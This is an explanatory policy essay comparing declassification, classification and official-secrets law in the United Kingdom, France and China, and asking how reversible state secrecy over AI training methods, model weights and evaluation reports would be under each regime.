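# Declassification rules in the United Kingdom, France and China, and how reversible secrecy over AI work would be under them

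## What declassification is, and what would make AI secrecy reversible

Declassification ends the secret status that a government has given to information. Classification is an official decision that only approved people may see a document, a device or a piece of knowledge. States classify information mostly to protect their defence, intelligence work and dealings with other states. Nearly all of them also have rules for ending the secrecy, and these rules differ widely in who may end it, how long it can last and what the public gets afterwards.

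The United Kingdom, France and China publish their declassification rules, but officials drafted them mainly with paper files, computer disks and military equipment in mind, so how they would apply to an AI model is largely inference. People have begun to propose that governments classify AI research, usually as a precaution, and a precaution is easier to accept if somebody can later undo it. Reversibility here covers how far and how soon secrecy can end, who decides to end it, and whether openness then actually returns.

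### Three separate steps

Release, which means making a record available to the public, is a further step that can come years after declassification. Newspapers often use "declassified" as if it meant "published".

The UK government's *Guidance 1.7*, a set of answers for civil servants, gives the example of papers about a closely held announcement, which may be SECRET until the announcement and OFFICIAL, the lowest British level, afterwards. The official who created the papers must re-mark them and tell everyone who holds a copy. Suppose the announcement concerned a contract for a new computing centre, and the file also holds the legal advice and the losing bids. After the announcement, none of this is SECRET any longer, but it isn't public either. Staff may pass it only to colleagues who need it for their work. A journalist who wants it must file a freedom-of-information request, which the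 department may still refuse on other grounds, such as harm to a bidder's business. If officials clear the papers for publication, they put a separate marking, FOR PUBLIC RELEASE, on the published copy under the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024).

Records can also be released without being formally declassified. The Cabinet Office tells departments that a classification is not in itself a reason to refuse a freedom-of-information request, and that they must consider each request on its merits. It also tells them to leave the markings on historical records unchanged, so a reader at The National Archives can open a file that still bears its old SECRET stamp.

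In France the author of a classified document writes an end date on it, and the classification lapses on that date without a further decision. Under the *Instruction ministérielle sur la protection du secret de la défense nationale* (2021), which governs the Prime Minister's departments, an official must still examine the declassified document individually before anyone outside may read it. The Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire relative à l'organisation ministérielle de la protection du secret* (2026) gives its staff a shorter version, in which the document is declassified and open once the term has run out, with no action by security officers. The two texts are compatible if archivists do the examination, but the Justice Ministry does not mention an examination at that point.

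According to a timeline from the Ministère de la Culture (2021), a French instruction of 2011 required officials to declassify old documents even after the public had become entitled to read them. In July 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, struck down a later version of the instruction. A law passed that month now ends a document's classification automatically when the public becomes entitled to read it.

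### The levels in the three countries

Classified material is graded by the harm that its disclosure would do.

| Country | Levels, highest first | Protected material outside or beneath them |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | TOP SECRET, SECRET, OFFICIAL | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a marking within the lowest level |
| France (since July 2021) | Très Secret, Secret | Diffusion Restreinte, a handling marking |
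| China | top secret, secret, confidential | work secrets, official information whose leak would cause some harm |

In the United Kingdom, secrecy in the ordinary sense starts at SECRET, which the Cabinet Office reserves for material whose compromise could threaten life or seriously damage the country's security, foreign relations or finances. The level below, OFFICIAL, covers most of what the public sector produces and applies by default, even to a page with no marking. Nobody needs national security vetting to see it. OFFICIAL is the lowest level, so a British document that loses its secrecy becomes OFFICIAL and stays there, even after publication.

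France reduced its classification scheme to two levels on 1 July 2021, and the Ministère de la Justice was still using them in March 2026. Secret covers material whose disclosure would harm national defence and security, and Très Secret covers material whose disclosure would have exceptionally grave consequences. Older documents marked Confidentiel Défense or Secret Défense keep their markings and legal protection.

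China's three levels come from its Law on Guarding State Secrets, which the legislature last revised in 2024. English translations of the levels' names vary, and the middle level, *jimi*, appears as "secret" in some versions and "highly secret" in others.

### Why secrecy over AI work is under discussion

The best-known call for state-level secrecy came in 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his essay series Situational Awareness. He argued that American companies were developing what would become their country's most important defence secrets and guarding them about as well as an ordinary start-up guards its software. He wanted to protect two assets. The first was model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the file can run the model without the money and people that went into making it. The second was the know-how for building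 models, which he thought would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. His remedies were all ways of keeping material in, and they included data centres cut off from outside networks, secure rooms for researchers, and security clearances. He thought these were possible only with government help. He expected key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and he called that loss irreversible.

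Much of the appeal of secrecy comes from the argument that it is reversible. A government that releases a dangerous method or a set of model weights cannot take it back, whereas a government that keeps it secret can, in principle, release it later. Classifying first and deciding later therefore looks prudent, but the argument holds only if the government could really change its mind. That depends on declassification rules, which people who write about AI security seldom discuss.

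In September 2025, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) set out a legal design for such secrecy and examined whether the United States could lawfully classify AI research, including research that companies and universities fund themselves. Its model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nuclear weapons data secret from the moment anyone produced it, inside government or out. Mark and Scher found no existing power to do the same for AI, so Congress would have to create one. The larger obstacle is the constitutional protection of speech. To stop a publication in advance, the US government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". For nuclear weapons data, officials could point to what the bomb had done, but Mark and Scher thought the evidence on AI might not satisfy a court.

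The one case they found that directly tested the nuclear rule offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to classify information. In 1979 a federal court stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject.

Mark and Scher write that they do not specifically endorse prioritizing these policies, though elsewhere in the paper they call the policies sound. They say that researchers would release their findings once the government had declassified them. Their nuclear model works the same way. Since 1954 officials have been able to remove data from the secret category if publication poses no undue risk, but without such a decision the data stay secret indefinitely.

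Both proposals are American, but official secrecy already applies to one part of AI policy, and it affects other countries. In June 2026, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, the White House set up a voluntary scheme in which the US government sees certain new models before anyone else. The threshold for inclusion is classified. Ten days later the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company suspended access for every customer. The order was a control on access, not classification, since the models' existence and general abilities were public. It still showed allied governments how quickly they could lose the use of a foreign system. RUSI also reports that a group of firms including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Such companies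 routinely do classified work, so part of a British AI project could plausibly be classified SECRET, though nothing in the announcement amounts to that.

Most AI secrets currently belong to companies. AI laboratories used to publish nearly everything, but Aschenbrenner noted in Situational Awareness that the leading ones had stopped, and he expected this to widen the gap between them and everyone else. By mid-2026, however, RUSI reported that some models with freely available weights were closing in on the best private ones in tests of hacking ability. Leaks or independent discovery could explain this, and the test results alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

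The law protects a company's know-how as a trade secret for as long as the company keeps it secret and that secrecy gives it commercial value, with no set release date. State classification usually has some kind of time limit, so in principle it could be more reversible. But a government would probably classify work that the company was already keeping secret, and that work would still be a trade secret when the classification expired.

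### Five questions to put to any secrecy rule

1. *Who can lift the secrecy?* In Britain only the information's creator, in the organisation where it originated, may change a classification. In France the decision belongs to the authority that issued the document. An official elsewhere who thinks the secrecy mistaken can ask, and no more.

2. *Does anything force it to end?* Some terms run out by themselves, while others need someone to act. French authors must normally set a date when they classify. A British SECRET marking has no date unless the author adds one, for instance with the EMBARGOED instruction. Behind these stand the general periods, 20 years in Britain, 50 in France and 10 to 30 in China according to level, and each of them can be extended or has exceptions.

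3. *Which exceptions have no end date?* A general period is worth little to someone whose subject falls outside it. Troop movements lose their value within weeks, but a weapon design stays useful for as long as it works, and governments hold on to that kind of knowledge longest. Much therefore depends on whether officials would treat AI work as ordinary government business or as something closer to weapons data.

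4. *Can an outsider challenge it?* Under the British policy, people who use a classified document may dispute its marking with a reasoned argument, but they are insiders already. Outsiders have freedom-of-information requests, requests to archives and the courts. The French instruction that fell in July 2021 did so seven months after a challenge reached the Conseil d'État. All of this presupposes that the outsider knows, or at least suspects, that the secret exists.

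5. *Does lifting it restore openness?* The papers may still be closed for reasons of privacy or commerce. They may also be gone: at the 20-year point British departments must destroy whatever they no longer need and archivists have not selected. Even where the record survives, a research field that stopped publishing does not start again because one file has opened.

A trade secret does badly on nearly all of these. Only the owner can lift it, short of a court order or a leak, and nothing forces the owner to. Freedom-of-information law gives the public no general right to a private company's files. An outsider's best recourse is to work out the method independently, which trade secret law permits. Official secrecy over AI may improve on trade secrecy in one respect. But a state that classified a method and enforced the secrecy against everyone, as the American nuclear rule does, could make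 matters worse by forbidding even independent discoverers to publish.

### A training method, a set of weights and an evaluation report

Kinds of AI work differ in ways that can make the same rule mild for one and drastic for another. For example, a method can be rediscovered, model weights can be copied, and a report can cause embarrassment.

The training method is a combination of algorithms, data preparation and settings that yields a better model for the same computing power. It exists in code and in people's heads. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner guessed that only some dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough, although thousands had access at the time. If a rival finds the same method, secrecy no longer keeps it from that rival, but it still stops the original team from discussing in public what others are publishing.

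Model weights are harder to rediscover exactly and far easier to take. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft because the file is still there. Publication is just as final, since nobody can recall copies from other people's machines. A model released after 20 years would probably be obsolete, so for weights a term of decades may be close to permanent secrecy in practice. In France, a computer storage medium keeps the highest classification of anything it has ever held, and officials can declassify it only after declassifying everything on it. This rule could also apply to weights, but the French government wrote it for disks and USB sticks, and extending it to a model trained on secret documents would be a guess about how officials might reason.

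The third example is a report in which government testers describe how far a model helped them towards a weapon, such as a biological one. Some pages would be dangerous, such as those containing the prompts that got past the model's safeguards. Others would be embarrassing, for example because they show that the developer had already put the model on sale or that the testers had only a week. In principle secrecy is for the dangerous pages, but the British definitions are broader. The harms that the Cabinet Office lists for SECRET include serious damage to the country's international reputation, and for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE it is enough that a leak would probably do moderate damage to the reputation of the organisation concerned. The French Ministère de la Justice likewise suggests that staff deciding what to classify consider the effect on the image of a person described in a note. An official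 could therefore justify withholding the embarrassing pages without stretching the wording very far.

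## How AI work could become an official secret

An official who wants to keep part of an evaluation report secret needs some authority over the report. If government testers wrote it, officials have that authority from the first draft. Training methods and model weights usually belong to companies, and the three countries differ most in how they treat companies without government contracts. British and French secrecy rules largely do not apply to such companies. Chinese rules may apply, though two sets of provisions now in force seem to conflict on this point.

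### United Kingdom: government policy and contracts

No Act of Parliament defines SECRET or TOP SECRET. The levels come from Cabinet Office policy, which ministers can change without a vote in Parliament. A marking therefore works as an instruction to people who already have obligations to the government, such as civil servants, soldiers and firms under contract. Criminal law also protects some information, but the offences in the Official Secrets Act 1989 depend mainly on the subject of the information and the damage from its disclosure, rather than on its marking.

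The British government can easily classify AI work done by its own staff. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff can mark a report on a model's weakness SECRET if the contents meet the Cabinet Office's definition. That marking would not stop the model's developer from publishing its own tests of the same weakness, unless the developer had agreed not to.

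The Ministry of Defence brings firms into classified work by contract, with a security aspects letter that lists which parts of the job are classified and at what level. A firm that will keep SECRET material on its own premises also needs a Facility Security Clearance. If a company adapted its commercial model to recognise submarines from classified sonar recordings, the letter would almost certainly cover the recordings and the model's performance figures, and probably the adapted weights. The original commercial model would remain the company's own.

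It is harder to say whether secrecy would cover a general training trick that the company's engineers discovered during the work, because the trick reveals nothing about the recordings and would improve every other product the company sells. Whether the engineers could publish it would depend on the wording of the letter and on the contract's terms on publication and intellectual property. A company that cares about this would benefit from settling it before signing.

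A company that develops a method with its own money has no such letter. Officials can ask it to keep the method quiet, or offer it a contract that requires silence, but they have no general power to classify the method. Parliament could create one, and it has allowed something similar for nuclear technology, though not for AI. The Uranium Enrichment Technology (Prohibition on Disclosure) Regulations 2004 restrict what anyone, including private owners, may disclose about enrichment.

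A marking cannot restrict access to open weights, because outsiders already have them. Officials could still classify what they know about an open model, such as the results of a test in which it helped to break into a power station's controls. The status of training data would depend on its source. Web text stays public however much of it a laboratory collects, while a data set borrowed from a government department keeps the department's marking and conditions.

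### France: a definition in the criminal code

Article 413-9 of the French penal code defines a national defence secret as a process, object, document, piece of information, computer network, set of computerised data or file that concerns national defence and that an authority has classified to restrict access. Both conditions are necessary, so a dangerous method that nobody has classified is not a defence secret. The definition is broad enough to cover AI work without amendment, because a training method is a process and a set of weights is a file.

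Officials may classify material if disclosing it could harm national defence or if access to it could lead somebody to a defence secret. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, so a person with the weights of a model trained on secret documents might recover parts of those documents. An official could therefore classify the weights even if the model had no military use. This is an inference, as legislators wrote the rule long before such models existed.

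The scope of "national defence" is less clear. Article 410-1, in the same part of the code, includes the essential elements of France's scientific and economic potential among the nation's fundamental interests. An official might therefore argue that a leading AI method deserves classification for its economic value alone. But Article 413-9 mentions only national defence, and a court might not accept the argument.

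The general interministerial instruction on defence secrecy, known as IGI 1300, sets out the procedure. Its current version dates from August 2021. A company that is to hold secrets needs its own clearance, its staff need personal clearances, and a security plan attached to the contract identifies what is secret. The sonar company would therefore be in much the same position in France as in Britain. So would a laboratory with no state contract, because the instruction covers the state's own information and the firms that work for it, and does not let officials classify a private laboratory's own work.

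France has a lesser control, the *zone à régime restrictif* (ZRR, or restricted research zone), for research that is sensitive but not secret. A ZRR can cover the premises and computer systems of public or private laboratories. The government uses it where outsiders could exploit the work to damage the country's economic interests, strengthen a foreign military, or help with weapons proliferation or terrorism. Anyone who wants to work in the zone, from a visiting professor to a trainee, needs permission from the head of the institution, who must first obtain a favourable opinion from the ministry.

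People inside a ZRR can still publish, subject to their institution's precautions, and their results are not defence secrets. For a university group with an unusual training method, a ZRR therefore seems more likely than classification. It would also be easier to undo, because the ministry can remove the zone and the group will have kept publishing in the meantime. For the same reason, a ZRR would not stop the group from releasing open weights.

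### China: a list of harms and a duty to submit

Article 13 of China's State Secrets Law lists the fields in which officials must classify matters whose leak could damage national security and interests, and one of them is "secret matters in science and technology". NPC Observer's *保守国家秘密法（修订）*, which compares the 2010 and 2024 versions of the law, shows that the legislature kept this list unchanged in 2024. The phrase is circular, and the practical detail is in lower-level rules.

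The most important of these for research is 科学技术部、国家保密局's *科学技术保密规定* (2015), the Provisions on Science and Technology Secrecy, which the science ministry and the state secrecy administration issued together. Under article 9, officials must classify a scientific or technical matter if a leak could have any one of these effects:

- weaken the country's defence or public security
- reduce its international competitiveness in science and technology
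- hold back long-term economic and social development
- damage its reputation, rights and interests, or foreign relations

China's list differs from the British and French criteria because it covers competitiveness. A British official must identify something like serious damage to security or national finances before marking a document SECRET, and a French official must connect the material to national defence. A Chinese official can classify material because disclosing it would let foreign rivals catch up. A training method that puts a Chinese company ahead of its American competitors meets that test almost automatically.

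AI work would probably not be classified as top secret. Article 10 reserves that level for matters whose leak would cause especially grave damage, and officials are not to use it for other science and technology. A better way of preparing data would more plausibly be classified as secret or confidential, with a shorter standard term.

Article 11 bars officials from classifying anything that is already public in China or abroad, anything they cannot realistically keep within a limited circle, anything that has no international competitiveness and no bearing on defence or public security, and traditional crafts already in circulation. The first two exclusions matter for AI because several companies often arrive at similar ideas within months of each other and researchers change employers frequently.

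The 2015 Provisions appear to remain in force, although the state secrecy administration has since rewritten its general rules as 国家保密局's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), the Provisions on the Administration of Classifying State Secrets. The final article of the new rules repeals two older sets, from 2014 and 2017, but not the 2015 Provisions. An official dealing with an AI method would therefore have to read the 2015 and 2025 rules together.

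#### Who has to come forward

In China, central and provincial bodies can classify at all three levels, and city-level bodies at the lower two. They can also grant this power to other organisations. Under the 2025 provisions, an organisation qualifies if it has produced an average of at least six state secrets a year over the previous three years. The grant normally lasts no more than five years. An agency can also authorise a contractor to classify particular matters arising from the agency's secret work. A state AI institute could therefore gain the power to classify its own results.

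Derivative classification requires no classification authority. A contractor who writes a technical plan that expands on a secret specification must give the plan the same secrecy level and term as the specification. Under the 2025 provisions, this applies only if the new document summarises, compiles or spells out the secret content. A purchase order for graphics chips would therefore not become secret just because a secret project needed the chips.

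Under the 2015 Provisions, an organisation with no power to classify also has a duty to protect anything it produces that it thinks should be secret. It must then submit the material to a superior body, or to the ministry responsible for its field, or failing both, to the provincial science department. If a product needs official approval to enter the market, the organisation submits the request to the ministry that gives the approval. China requires many public chatbots to register with the internet regulator, and officials might treat this as an approval of that kind, but the text does not settle the point.

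Individuals have the same duty. Once evaluation and testing have shown that a person's result is mature and reliable, and it meets the harm test in article 9, the person must submit it to the provincial science department. Britain and France have no general duty of this kind, so an independent researcher there who finds a better training method can publish it without asking anybody.

It is less certain that the duty binds an ordinary private company. The 2015 Provisions apply to state organs and units "involved with" scientific state secrets, and to individuals. A commercial laboratory could argue that it has no state secrets and so is not such a unit. An official could answer that the laboratory became one when it produced a method that meets article 9. Individual engineers would find it harder to argue that the Provisions don't apply to them, because the text covers individuals in more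 general terms.

#### A private method

Suppose a private Chinese laboratory with no state funding finds a training method that halves the computing power it needs, and tells nobody. Under the 2015 text, the method looks like a candidate for secrecy, because China would lose a lead if it leaked. Under the 2025 text, it looks exempt, because article 29 says officials may not classify commercial secrets, and the method is plainly one.

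One way to reconcile the two is to read article 29 as a true exemption. The company would then keep its trade secret unless the state bought it or funded its development. 国家市场监督管理总局's *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), the market regulator's trade secret provisions in force since June 2026, would protect the method instead. They leave enforcement to market regulators and encourage firms to build their own protection systems.

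On the other reading, article 29 only stops officials from classifying ordinary business information. A method that also meets the harm test in article 9 would be more than a commercial secret, so the exemption would not cover it. The rules that the state-assets regulator issued in 2010 for China's centrally owned companies support this reading. Under those rules, the companies must protect technical information as a state secret if it falls within the official scope of state secrets, and a trade secret may become a state secret when that scope changes. The rules apply only to state firms, so they are weak evidence.

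I found no published decision that settles the matter, but the second reading seems more likely to prevail when the stakes are high. Under article 35 of the 2015 Provisions, the company would then need permission from the classifying body to transfer the method even inside China, and permission from a higher authority to use it in a foreign subsidiary or a joint venture. Unlike the owner of a trade secret, it could not publish the method whenever it liked.

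Outsiders cannot check which AI matters officials regard as secret. Officials must classify according to official scope lists, which set out the secret matters in each field, with their level and maximum term. The authorities give these lists only to the bodies concerned, and a list can itself be a state secret. The lists may include an entry for training methods, or they may not cover AI at all, in which case the broad wording of article 9 would have had little practical effect so far.

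#### Open weights

Published weights are the clearest case under the Chinese rules, because both the 2015 and 2025 texts exclude them from classification. The 2015 text excludes whatever is already public at home or abroad, while the 2025 text excludes what someone has *lawfully* made public or what officials can no longer contain. If a thief posted a company's weights online, officials might say that the publication was unlawful, but they would still have to explain how they meant to contain a file that thousands of people had downloaded.

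Even after a model's weights are released, the exclusion does not prevent officials from classifying the training recipe, the data or the next, unreleased version. The wording of the 2015 Provisions also helps an official who wants to classify unreleased weights, because it lists "parameters", along with key technical know-how and processes, among the core points that a classified project must protect. The drafters presumably had temperatures, pressures and alloy mixtures in mind, but the Chinese word, *canshu*, is also the ordinary word for the numbers in a trained model.

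#### Training data

Data is the one area where the recent rules come closer to covering AI. Article 36 of China's State Secrets Law, added in 2024, deals with data that become a state secret when combined. Article 35 of the 2025 provisions sets out the procedure. If combined data match an entry in a scope list, the organisation must manage them accordingly. If no list mentions them but they reach "a certain precision or scale" and meet the law's harm test, the organisation must protect them first and then ask the central ministry for that field to decide.

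The provisions set no numerical threshold for precision or scale. A laboratory that trained on public web pages would presumably fall outside the rule, since anyone can read those pages. One that combined satellite images, freight movements and phone location records might not, even if it had bought every data set legally. Its engineers might first learn of the problem when they described the collection in a technical report.

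It is uncertain whether a model trained on such a collection would also become secret. Derivative classification applies to material that summarises or compiles secret content. One could describe a trained model as a very compressed summary of its data, though its weights arguably contain nothing a reader would recognise as that data. A cautious official would probably classify the weights until somebody had tested how much of the data could be extracted from them.

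### Secrecy orders on patents

A government can use the patent system to silence a private inventor without relying on a contract. Patent offices normally publish each application, so all three countries first check whether the contents are dangerous. They differ in what happens if officials do nothing.

| | United Kingdom | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Patents Act 1977, section 22 | Intellectual property code, articles L612-8 to L612-10 | 2015 Provisions, article 39 |
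| How secrecy starts | Head of the patent office issues directions | Automatically, for every application | Officials classify the invention |
| How long it lasts | Until the minister finds it unnecessary | Five months, then one-year extensions | Until declassification |
| Review | Within nine months of filing, then at least yearly | At each extension | As for other state secrets |
| Payment to the inventor | At the minister's discretion, for hardship | A right, to the extent of the loss | None in article 39 |

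In Britain the defence authorities give the patent office descriptions of sensitive subject matter, and the office orders that matching applications not be published. The minister must reconsider each case regularly. The order stays in force until the minister tells the office that publication would no longer do harm, so the application stays secret if the review is neglected. The office can examine the application while the order is in force, but it cannot grant the patent.

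Under French law, a patent applicant may not freely disclose or exploit an invention until the authorities give permission, but permission is automatic after five months unless the defence minister asks for an extension. Each extension lasts at most a year, and the restriction ends if the government does not renew it.

In China, an invention classified as top secret cannot receive any kind of patent. At the two lower levels of classification, the classifying body may allow a confidential patent, which the patent office grants but does not publish. An owner who wants an ordinary patent must have the invention declassified first.

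These powers have a large gap for AI. Inventors get a patent in exchange for publishing, so a laboratory that never intends to publish has no reason to apply. British law also excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patents, and French law has a similar exclusion, so some training methods can't be patented at all. A secrecy order would mostly catch companies that wanted to publish their methods in exchange for a monopoly. It would miss the laboratories that guard their methods most closely, because they would never apply.

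### Export control without classification

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on AI, which work quite differently from secrecy. Their draft revises the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI, and the rest cover solar power and biotechnology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) gives 15 November as the deadline for public comments, and until a final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies beforehand.

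The outright ban would be narrow. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work. It would also cover software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code.

The licensing requirement covers more commercial work. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article for a Guangdong magazine, lists the thresholds for large models. A model's core technology would need a licence if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's ten most capable.

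The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Whether it covers a model that meets its thresholds therefore depends largely on whether the model is open. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it gets no exemption. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten, so the draft would cover it if its developer had not published the complete weights under a permissive licence. 荣 reads the draft as also exempting the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

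New open releases of AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, with approval more or less on filing, according to the commerce ministry's spokesperson in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript from the state broadcaster. A developer would still have to file before releasing a listed technology. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, relays a report from an account affiliated with state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October. The government would learn of each release in advance, and it could later make the licence less automatic.

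The ministry also treats using a model differently from possessing it. According to its answers in 第一财经's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026), installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export. The controls do not apply to foreign customers who use the same model through an app, website or programming interface, because they receive no technology. A company that runs the model on its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence.

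None of this makes AI work a state secret. Chinese engineers may discuss a listed method with colleagues at home, and the catalogue and its thresholds are public, so a company can work out whether its technology is covered. The ministries also promise to take technologies off the list as they become outdated. Restrictions on a commercial method would be easier to reverse under this regime than under an unpublished scope list. But a ministry can tighten a list as easily as it can relax one, and AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

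Governments can also block company sales and technology licences. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, for at least two billion dollars. China's investment reviewers prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Britain used a comparable power in July 2022, when ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. The university's researchers remained free to publish about the technology.

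### AI work that governments already keep secret

Some AI work in these countries is classified, and the French government openly acknowledges this. In September 2025 the armed forces minister inaugurated Asgard, a supercomputer at Mont-Valérien outside Paris that the ministry built to run AI on classified data. The ministry later announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, the French developer best known for its open-weight models. The *Financial Times* reported in 2021 that Britain's intelligence agencies had arranged to keep classified material on Amazon's cloud, partly to make more use of AI.

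China publishes less about its secrecy rules. Article 41 of the 2015 Provisions leaves defence science to separate departmental rules, so the four harms and the exclusions for public knowledge may not apply to military AI. Firms need a secrecy qualification before they start developing or producing weapons.

There is no well-known case of any of the three governments announcing that it had classified a particular training method or set of weights. This is only weak evidence that none of them has classified one, since an announcement would reveal part of the secret.

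## Who is bound to silence, and for how long

Declassification rules deal mainly with files, but an engineer who leaves a secret AI project still knows how the training method works. Other rules, mostly criminal law, determine what the engineer may say afterwards, and in Britain these can still apply after the file is declassified. A former British intelligence officer needs permission even to discuss papers that anyone can read at The National Archives. In France the main offence covers only information that is still classified. In China the duty of silence also ends when the information stops being secret, but the state restricts where people may work and travel for some years after they leave a secret post.

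### Britain: the Official Secrets Act 1989

Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a person's duty depends on their job and on the subject of the information. The Act applies equally to people who never signed anything, and "signing the Official Secrets Act" is only a reminder of the duty.

Section 1 sets the strictest rule, which applies to current and former members of the security and intelligence services. They commit an offence if they disclose, without lawful authority, any information about security or intelligence that they obtained through their work. Prosecutors need not show that the disclosure did harm. The offence also covers statements that only purport to reveal such information, so the information need not be true.

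A minister can put other people under this rule by written notice if their work is connected with the agencies and national security requires it. A tester at the AI Security Institute who helped GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, assess a hacking tool might receive such a notice. The notice lasts five years. The minister can renew it but must revoke it once the work no longer justifies it. Even after the notice ends, the tester must keep silent for life about whatever they learned while it was in force.

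Other people who work for the government are either Crown servants, such as civil servants, soldiers and police officers, or government contractors. Contractors are people who supply goods or services to ministers, the armed forces or the agencies, and any of their employees who do the work. In most fields, they commit an offence only if the disclosure causes damage or would be likely to.

| Section | Subject | Harm that prosecutors must show, as a fact or a likelihood |
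|---|---|---|
| 1(3) | Security and intelligence | Damage to the work of the agencies |
| 2 | Defence | Damage to the forces' capability, loss of life, injury to their members, serious damage to equipment, or danger to British interests or citizens abroad |
| 3 | International relations | Danger to British interests or citizens abroad, or serious obstruction of those interests |
| 4 | Crime and surveillance | A crime, an escape from custody or an obstacle to police work; none for material from surveillance warrants |

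The company that adapted its model to recognise submarines would be a contractor, and so would its engineers. "Defence" in section 2 includes the forces' equipment and research relating to it, so it covers the model's performance figures. Publishing them would be an offence if it showed an enemy how to avoid detection. The case against publishing the general training trick would be weaker. Prosecutors could say it came from defence research, but they would struggle to show that the navy was worse off because other people knew how to train models more cheaply.

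These tests would also distinguish between the pages of an evaluation report better than the markings do. A civil servant who posted the prompts that got past a model's safeguards might commit an offence under section 4, whatever the marking on the page, if the prompts were likely to lead to crimes. Posting the page that shows the testers had only a week would probably not be a crime, though the civil servant could still lose their job.

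A damage test has no expiry date, but it becomes harder to meet over time. Once several companies have published a method, it is hard to argue that another description of it harms the armed forces. AI methods may reach that point within a few years. The rule for intelligence staff works differently because it doesn't require proof of harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and in England, Wales and Northern Ireland most prosecutions need the consent of the Attorney General or the Northern Irish equivalent. The Act also applies to British citizens and Crown servants abroad. It does not cover contractors' foreign employees in the same way, so a French engineer from the sonar company who went home and published from Paris would probably not be covered. This gap is larger for AI teams than for traditional arms firms because AI teams recruit internationally.

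#### People who receive a secret

Section 5 covers people who receive protected information without being Crown servants or contractors, such as a journalist with a leaked report or a researcher at a rival laboratory. They commit an offence by passing it on if they know, or have good reason to believe, that it is protected and that it was disclosed without authority or given in confidence. If the subject is intelligence, defence or international relations, prosecutors must also prove that the new disclosure was damaging and that the person knew or should have known it would be.

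That is harder to prove than the case against the original source. The journalist may still face other charges, such as encouraging an intelligence officer to break section 1, according to Oxford University Press's teaching material for the journalism-law textbook *McNae's*.

Unlike the American nuclear rule, Section 5 does not cover independent discovery. A researcher who independently works out a classified training method has received nothing from the government, and so is free to publish it unless Parliament changes the law.

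#### No public interest defence

David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave documents to the *Mail on Sunday* in 1997 because he believed they showed wrongdoing. Prosecutors charged him under sections 1 and 4. He argued that the public interest justified the disclosure, and that a law without such a defence violated his right to free expression. In *R v Shayler* (2002) the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected both arguments. The judges held that the ban was proportionate because an officer could take a concern to designated officials, or ask for permission to publish and challenge a refusal in court. A jury later convicted Shayler, and he received six months in prison.

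The same reasoning would apply to an AI tester under a section 1 notice who thought ministers were ignoring a dangerous result. After leaving the job, the tester could lawfully tell a Crown servant whose functions covered the matter, such as a police officer. An ordinary member of Parliament is not a Crown servant, so telling one would require authorisation. General whistleblowing law does not protect a worker whose disclosure is a crime.

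In 2020 the Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, recommended a public interest defence for anyone charged under the 1989 Act and an independent commissioner to investigate concerns. But it also proposed making civil servants and contractors easier to prosecute. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove damage, only that the person knew or should have known that damage was likely. The Commission also wanted longer sentences for the most serious cases.

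The Home Office consulted on these ideas in 2021. It doubted that a public interest defence was the right answer, and in 2022 it decided to leave the 1989 Act out of its new national security bill. In July 2026 the Act still had no such defence, and prosecutors still had to prove damage.

#### Speaking after official publication

The Act sets no date on which the duty of secrecy ends. The 20-year rule, which governs when departments hand their records to The National Archives, does not amend the Act, so opening a file does not formally change the duties of the people who worked on it.

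This hardly matters for most civil servants and contractors, since repeating what the government has published is unlikely to cause further damage. They would still have to be careful not to add unpublished details. If the government released an evaluation report with the model's name blacked out, a former tester who supplied the name would be disclosing something new.

Former intelligence officers have no such protection. The only express exception for published information is in section 6, which covers secrets that Britain has given to another state in confidence. Under that section, it is no offence to repeat what the other state has already allowed the public to see. The lack of a similar exception in section 1 suggests that Parliament meant section 1 to apply even after publication. A former officer could argue that opening a file amounts to permission to discuss it, or could plead an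 honest and reasonable belief that they had permission. The argument appears untested. An Attorney General would have little reason to approve a prosecution over an open file, so the practical risk is small, but the officer would be relying on the government's restraint.

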